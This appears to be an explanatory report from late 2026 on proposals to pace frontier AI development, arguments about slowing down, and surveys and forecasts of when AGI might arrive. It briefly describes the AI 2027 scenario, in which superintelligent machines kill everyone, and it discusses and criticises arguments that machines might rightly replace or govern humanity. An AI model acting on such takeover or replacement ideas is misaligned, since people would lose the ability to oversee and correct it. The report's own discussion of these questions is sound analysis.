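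In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators in AI companies and having democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of frontier development. He also proposed seeking safety agreements with China while keeping export controls on chips. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that other major developers backed him but policymakers' reactions were mixed.

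Later that month, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump that includes internal and external safety auditors. The accord is voluntary, but *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has since set a deadline of 31 December for developers to hire the external auditors.

Anthropic and OpenAI both went further on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) set out principles for legislation, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model to make future ones more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) says the wait could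 grow over time. Amodei wants Congress to require everyone to wait 60 to 90 days.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a 14-day wait absurdly short. He supposes that runaway self-improvement would take six more generations of Claude. Waiting 14 days for each would add only 84 days in total, while waiting 90 days for each would add about a year and a half.

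A fixed wait matters more as the process speeds up, however. If a generation takes three months, a 14-day wait makes it about 16% longer, but if a generation takes one week, the same wait triples it. Ord showed that growth can head towards infinity only if the time between generations shrinks towards zero, which a fixed wait would prevent. But the company could avoid the wait by labelling research as safety research, which is exempt, because it decides what counts as safety.

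Outsiders can't easily check the delay either. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the personal blog Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date. It also reports that the company told investors in October about a delay of more than a month. That disclosure makes the delay more believable, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but it also means the November announcement was only partly new.

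OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes a different kind of limit, on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, the company thinks perplexity, used alongside other tests, is the most promising basis for the limit's thresholds. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

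Companies can calculate a model's perplexity cheaply and consistently, but it is an odd way to compare machines with people. By 2022, language models were already better than people at predicting the next token, so a perplexity score doesn't correspond to any level of human ability, and someone would still have to decide which score is too far beyond us.

Three bills in Congress would replace promises with rules. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest, because it would let a federal agency limit how fast capabilities grow and require human oversight of AI research. But most of it wouldn't take effect for 18 months. If METR's time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they would be 32 times as long by then.

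### The case against slowing down

Slowing down delays benefits. If AI can help cure a disease, a slowdown means more people die of it before the cure arrives. Amodei gives this as one reason for opposing a full stop, along with his belief that people can build AI safely and his fear that authoritarian states would build it first.

President Trump also worries about coming second to China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* finds this fear exaggerated. It estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work closely, for example by training on the outputs of American models. If American companies held new models back for an extra six months, their Chinese competitors would have to wait longer to learn from them, and the gap might hardly change.

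The estimates are rough, but the reasoning weakens the claim that any slowdown would give China the lead. The reasoning supports a slowdown much better than a halt, since a competitor six months behind will eventually catch up with a company that has stopped. A company that withholds a finished model can also still use it internally to build the next one.

Another objection concerns who would have the power to slow or stop AI. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) that Amodei explains how to align AI but not how to align the officials who could switch it off. He also thinks the leading companies would write the rules to keep others out. His fear of concentrated power is reasonable, though leaving the companies alone could also concentrate power. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, warns in CBS News' *Humans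 are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* that if companies succeeded in controlling superintelligence, a handful of people would gain unprecedented power. Chan and colleagues similarly worry that a decisive lead in AI could erode checks and balances.

Some humans could therefore keep control of AI without humanity as a whole having it. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, quoted in Common Dreams, thinks that superintelligence isn't coming and that the real danger is the people who own the technology. Someone who agrees with her could still support outside audits and limits on what companies may delegate to AI, but would have little reason to want a limit on how fast AI improves itself.

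### Whether handing over would be a loss

Some people think humanity should welcome better successors. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as humanity's descendants, and children normally take over from their parents. The philosopher Derek Shiller argued more carefully in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) that we have strong reason to leave a much better world to the future if doing so requires comparatively little sacrifice. Artificial beings might have much better lives than ours, so on his argument we might have reason to let them replace us. Anyone who objects that artificial beings would only be machines has to explain why it matters what a mind is made of if its life goes well.

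The argument for letting more capable machines replace people holds only if the machines have lives that can go well. Finding better proofs doesn't show that a machine feels anything, and if the machines feel nothing, nobody would be left to benefit from what they can do. Ability doesn't guarantee good values either, since a system can be extremely good at pursuing a worthless goal.

Even if the machines had good lives and good values, people alive now would have claims of their own. Being outperformed doesn't oblige them to give up control, just as parents don't owe their house to children who are more talented than they are. Tegmark asks why people should agree to stop being in charge at all. If the only answer is that their successors would live well, they have no reason of their own to agree. Shiller's condition that the loss be comparatively small also seems hard to meet if the people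 being replaced haven't agreed to it.

A milder proposal is that people survive but let wiser machines govern. If that led to fewer wars and better medicine, many people might accept it, just as they let a good adviser manage their savings. But a client can dismiss an adviser, and people might not be able to dismiss the machines. Kulveit and colleagues would consider it an enormous loss if people could no longer direct resources towards the ends they choose, even if their quality of life did not fall. Someone who cares only about how well lives go would disagree, and evidence about AI can't settle that disagreement.

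Even people who support handing control to machines have a reason to wait. Humanity could hand over control later, when it knew more about whether machines have experiences and what goals they pursue, but might be unable to reverse a handover that turned out to be a mistake. Waiting would prolong a lot of suffering if better minds could end it sooner. OpenAI goes further than favoring a delay, saying it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control over the future.

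## What researchers and forecasters expect

How long people have to make these decisions depends on when machines could surpass humans. Experts' estimates range from November 2026 to the next century.

### Tasks, occupations and a gap of 69 years

AI Impacts, a research group, has been asking AI researchers since 2016 when they expect advances in AI. In October 2023, it surveyed 2,778 researchers drawn from six leading AI venues for its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, which it thinks is probably the largest survey of its kind.

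The main question in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* was about "high-level machine intelligence", which the survey defined as the point when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without human help. It asked respondents to consider what would be feasible, even if no one adopted it, and to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

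In 2022, researchers' combined survey answers gave a 50% chance that AI would beat humans at all tasks by 2060, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. In the 2023 survey, the first after ChatGPT came out, the date was 2047. When AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in December 2024, the date was 2042.

In the 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked other participants when every occupation would become fully automatable, meaning that unaided machines could do it better and more cheaply than people.

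| Machines could do | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2027 | 2047 |
| Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 |

Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people should also be able to do every occupation. The dates in the second row should therefore be no later than those in the first, but the 50% date is 69 years later. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, treats this gap as an effect of wording.

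The word "task" may make people think of something like a test question, while "occupation" may bring to mind a nurse or a judge, and the trust and responsibility those jobs involve. Most respondents had probably never worked out a date before they saw the question, so its wording could have affected their answers a lot. The wording mattered less for the near future, since the two 10% dates are only ten years apart.

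Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, reports that 53% of the researchers thought that if AI did most research and development, the resulting feedback loop would be at least as likely as not to make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. Someone can expect this speedup after automation and still think that automation is decades away, so the finding is consistent with a median date of 2047.

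### The same event with a condition attached

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) in April and May 2026 for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. In this survey, AGI means a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

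The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Together, the experts' forecasts imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%), so the year by which AGI becomes more likely than not must be later. People often quote 2050 without mentioning the condition.

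The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that, within the next few years, AI would progress as much in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. AI forecasting experts put the chance at 20% and superforecasters at 8%. The superforecasters' estimate apparently rose to 18% when they assumed that AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects.

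This would require progress three times as fast as in 2018 to 2024. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October as in 2024 and 2025. That finding covers only one company and uses a different baseline, but it makes a threefold speed-up seem more likely than 8%.

### What 25 AI researchers said in private

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers to anonymous interviews about the reasons for their forecasts as well as the dates they predicted. Twenty-five agreed, and the interviews took place in August and September 2025, lasting 40 to 60 minutes each. Twenty of the 25 called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively.

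These counts can't represent the field as a whole. Field and colleagues found some participants by searching for papers with terms such as "intelligence explosion", and others through personal contacts and a training programme for AI safety researchers. People who find the subject silly were less likely to be invited, and probably less likely to accept.

Seventeen participants described much the same path, in which AI becomes very good at coding, then helps with research, and eventually does it alone. But sixteen doubted that growth would be explosive, often because of limited computing power or data. Fifteen distinguished between coming up with good research ideas and carrying them out, and most of them expected AI to find the ideas harder. One PhD student pointed out that even experts can't tell in advance which idea will transform a field. A year later, OpenAI's staff credited people with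 nearly all the key ideas behind its models.

In 25 interviews, researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. The interviews suggest several reasons for the split. Company researchers had watched systems improve at close range and seen earlier arguments about their limits fail. They also worked where managers encouraged talk of self-improvement, and firm believers tend to join such companies. One student said that people who raised the subject in universities risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". The split may come from better evidence inside the companies or from who chooses to work there, and we can't tell which from these interviews.

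Field and colleagues also asked participants what would change their minds, and some of the answers can now be checked. One company researcher mentioned a time horizon of 40 hours, which was perhaps five doublings away. Fourteen months later, METR reported a horizon of about a working week. Another participant suggested a tenfold gain in researchers' productivity. Anthropic staff have since claimed such a gain in polls, but METR considered the polls very weak evidence. Several participants said automation would have arrived when companies no longer needed human researchers, but companies still need them.

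### A scenario that ran ahead of events

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes AI agents automating programming and then AI research by 2027. In one of its endings, superintelligent machines kill everyone by the mid-2030s. Eli Lifland, a co-author, says in a 2026 interview on the AXRP podcast (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*) that he and his colleagues accepted that such a detailed story was unlikely to come true exactly. Its overall timing was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing.

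Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian report from January 2026, says Kokotajlo's team had since pushed autonomous programming back to the early 2030s and superintelligence to 2034. Malcolm Murray, an author of the *International AI Safety Report*, said many others had also postponed their forecast dates over the previous year as they realised how uneven AI's performance was.

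Three months later, Kokotajlo moved his forecasts earlier again. His median date for an "automated coder" went from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for programming.

In August, the AI Futures Project, which produced the *AI 2027* scenario, judged that events were moving 70% to 90% as fast as the scenario had predicted. *AI 2027* correctly predicted that companies would automate much of their coding in early 2026, but wrongly predicted that China would combine its AI projects by the middle of the year. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% it would arrive in early 2028.

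The project's favourite method starts from how much AI speeds up programmers. If AI makes them *u* times as fast, the method assumes that *u* − 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's estimates are a doubling every five months and a speed-up of 20 times when the automated coder arrives. The waiting time is then

5 × log<sub>2</sub>(19 / (*u* − 1)) months

The answer depends heavily on today's speed-up, which nobody has measured well.

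| Present speed-up | Where the figure comes from | Months to wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 times | Low end of METR's trial with programmers | 44 |
| 2 times | Kokotajlo's own median | 21 |
| 4 times | Anthropic's staff survey in April | 13 |
| 12 times | Anthropic's informal polls in October | 4 |

The twelvefold figure was for general productivity, so it doesn't strictly belong in this formula. But the spread from four months to almost four years shows how much a precise-looking date can depend on what engineers say about their own speed.

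Two other methods, based on time horizons and on company revenue, gave similar dates. The agreement made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident because he had guessed the inputs without calculating the results. But he chose all the inputs himself, with the same general outlook, and the AI Futures Project acknowledges that unconscious bias may have affected such choices. Another member of the team, Brendan Halstead, thought the model was overconfident and lowered its chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%.

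All these forecasts assume that companies move as fast as technically feasible. OpenAI and Anthropic have both since paused or delayed some of their training, so even a forecast that was exactly right about the feasible pace would give too early a date.

### How much the November results changed people's dates

Shane Legg, who co-founded Google DeepMind and helped devise the universal intelligence formula, has predicted a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028. He means an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. To qualify, it would also have to withstand months of teams with full access to the system searching for weak points. In September 2026 he was still comfortable with 50% and thought it premature to say anyone had achieved AGI, according to CNA's *DeepMind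 co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*.

After the Riemann proof and several other results in mathematics and physics, Legg raised his estimate from 50% to 65%, according to the Russian business magazine Inc. Russia. Nobody had independently checked all of those results. The increase is modest for someone who already expected rapid progress. It moves the odds from even to about 1.9 to 1, which suggests he thought November's events were nearly twice as likely if minimal AGI was close as if it was not.

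Gamblers reacted much more strongly. P versus NP, another Millennium Prize problem, is the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. thezvi reports that within a week of the Riemann proof, gamblers on real-money markets raised their estimate of the chance that someone would settle it before 2028 from 5% to more than 50%. He thought 5% had been too low and the new estimate was an overreaction.

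Legg's colleague Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had brought his estimate forward before the proof. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that he thought AGI was five to ten years away in December 2025, suggested around 2030 in May 2026, and said 2028 or 2029 that autumn. He cited progress with agents, but had also said in April that systems still needed to learn continuously, remember better and reason more consistently. He acknowledged choosing some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take the subject seriously, so that language may not be purely a forecast.

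### Arrived, close or far off

Sam Altman made a claim similar to Musk's before the proof, at a conference in Abu Dhabi in early November. He said that AI had mostly been less smart than the best scientists at the start of the year and was now "mostly smarter than them". In *Sam Altman Crows That AI Is Now Smarter Than the Brightest Human Scientists*, Landymore (2026) treats this as marketing and recalls that people mocked OpenAI for describing GPT-5 as having PhD-level intelligence.

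Altman's claim is plausible for well-defined mathematical problems, but the evidence is much weaker for the rest of a scientist's work, such as choosing which questions to pursue. It is also unclear how much of scientific work he means by "mostly."

Others think superintelligence is close but hasn't arrived, and see this as a reason to slow down. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had both said by March 2025 that it could come in as little as five years, according to Hastings-Woodhouse, and they co-wrote the September 2026 paper urging governments to prepare for an intelligence explosion. Jakub Pachocki, who also co-wrote it, responded to the events of November by calling for an industry-wide cap on AI development, according to the Hindustan Times article *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*. A week later, Amodei proposed a speed limit on self-improvement.

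At an NDTV event in October, Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, gave one of the shortest estimates. NDTV reports that he thought superintelligence could be 12 to 18 months away, though he also said current models struggled with some tasks people find easy.

LeCun thinks those easy tasks show that something basic is missing, since developers have billions of hours of driving data and a teenager needs only 20 hours of practice. As one reader pointed out, a 17-year-old has also had 17 years of training, but that is only about 150,000 hours, still far less than the driving data. LeCun's argument is strong evidence that people learn some things more efficiently than machines. It is weaker evidence about when machines will outperform people, because developers can make up for inefficient learning with more data where data are plentiful.

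Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, has said AGI is about a decade away, partly because models lack continual learning. He said this before the proof, which doesn't address his objection, since a model can find a proof without retaining anything from the experience. In *AI #197*, Zvi gives a recent example of uneven progress. He found GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than earlier models but worse in many practical ways, and mostly kept using a competitor's older model.

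Gary Marcus has long argued that systems like these are too unreliable to become AGI without new methods. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* (November 2025), he predicted that AGI would not arrive this decade and said that Kokotajlo now agreed with him. Kokotajlo later changed his mind, which weakens Marcus's appeal to his authority, but the prediction itself can't be judged until the decade ends.

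### Who gains from which date

Marcus also objected that scenarios like *AI 2027* are practically marketing for OpenAI and Anthropic, because investors pay more for a company that seems close to AGI. Anthropic's stock market launch was the biggest in history, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Musk owns a large share of a company that develops frontier models, and Altman was seeking new investment for OpenAI.

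Warnings can also help sell a product, because describing it as dangerous implies that it is powerful. But calls for binding limits are harder to explain as marketing, because a cap on development could cost OpenAI and Anthropic a lot of money. A limit could still benefit them if it held back smaller competitors more.

Sceptics have interests too. LeCun has founded a company to develop an alternative to language models, so he benefits if investors think the current approach will fail. Marcus has built much of his public reputation on criticizing it. Bengio leads a nonprofit that raises money to make AI safer. Academics can also harm their careers by taking an intelligence explosion seriously, as Field and colleagues heard. These interests don't show which side is right, but they are a reason to examine people's arguments and to give less weight to a predicted date that comes without an argument.

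### Wrong in both directions

Most forecasters expected the Riemann Hypothesis to remain unproved for much longer. Superforecasters had given a 10% chance that any further Millennium Prize problem would be solved by the end of 2026, according to Understanding AI. On Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, the expected date for a proof was in the 2040s in July and 2035 just before the announcement. Terence Tao had suggested 2050 only 35 days before the announcement. The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 had thought AI would need 27 years to become able to solve a problem of this kind.

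Claude's forecast was no better. According to thezvi, Claude put the chance of a proof within 40 days at 0.05% and described any estimate above 0.5% as badly miscalibrated. It later recognised that it should have considered why someone was asking.

One surprise doesn't show that a forecaster is bad. Events given a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, and when one does, it favours a forecaster who said 50% over one who said 10% by only 5 to 1. These misses also aren't independent, since nearly all of them concern the same proof. But if OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result holds up, the 2023 researchers' forecast was already too slow before November, because the result came less than three years into the 27 they predicted.

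A few people did expect the proof. In December 2024, Matt Schwartz bet the mathematician Daniel Litt $200 at even odds that someone would prove the hypothesis by the end of 2026, and he won about six weeks before the deadline. In July 2026, a pseudonymous poster even named 21 November, the day the Lean communities certified the proof, but also predicted that AI would overturn Gödel's theorem in February 2027, so the date was probably a joke that happened to come true.

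Other forecasts were too early. *AI 2027* ran ahead of events, some Metaculus dates for general AI moved later, and Good had expected an ultraintelligent machine before 2000. These forecasts mostly concerned AI that works without people across many kinds of task, whereas forecasters badly underestimated AI on the Riemann problem, a famous problem where a computer could check the answer. Either kind of miss, taken alone, could therefore be a misleading guide to whether the remaining dates will move earlier or later.

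### How far good forecasters can see

Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions that resolve within about a year. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that they could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. But a forecast of AGI in 2047 is for a date more than twenty years away, and nobody has a record of many AI forecasts that far ahead.

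AI systems are now about as good as these experts on ordinary forecasting questions. On 5 September 2026, an AI won Metaculus's seasonal tournament for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. These results are also evidence of what AI systems can do, because nobody can look up the answer to a question about the future, and feedback takes weeks or months. Specialist companies built the best of these systems by combining several models and giving them extra data, so the results don't show that a single general model can do the same.

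Many of the most important questions about AI are conditional, such as how much progress would speed up if companies automated their research. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year ago AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions, and that in November experts thought AI was still behind the best human forecasters. AI forecasters therefore can't yet settle the debate about AI's future.

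### How much of the disagreement is about words

The dates look less contradictory once each has its definition beside it.

| Forecast | What would have to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | A company would rather lose its programmers than its coding AI | 50% by mid-2028 |
| Legg, November 2026 | AI does the cognitive tasks most people do | 65% by 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | The first "general AI system" | Median October 2032 |
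| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 50% by 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, 2026 | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if before 2100 |

The first and last rows are compatible, because a company might do without human programmers long before AI was an excellent lawyer, teacher and manager. Legg's own forecast also depends on the definition. He expects full AGI, which would also be capable of exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years after minimal AGI. If minimal AGI arrives in 2028, full AGI follows between 2031 and 2034. The panel's median for a standard that seems roughly as demanding is 2050, at least 16 years later, and a difference in wording is unlikely to explain all of that gap.

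People also disagree about what AI will be able to do when the definition is clear. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a 2025 survey in which experts estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of them put it at 81% or more, and another quarter at 30% or less.

By contrast, Musk and LeCun mostly disagree about what to call a machine with uneven abilities. But agreeing on a definition would not settle whether machines will soon be as capable at driving and housework as at problems like the Riemann Hypothesis.

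Expert opinion is therefore a better reason to take an early date seriously than to believe any particular year. Even the researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a 10% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2027, which is high given the consequences. Their 50% date is much less reliable, since rewording the question moved it by 69 years. The most useful forecasters also say what they expect to happen along the way, as Kokotajlo did in *AI 2027*, so that others can check their forecasts before the final date.
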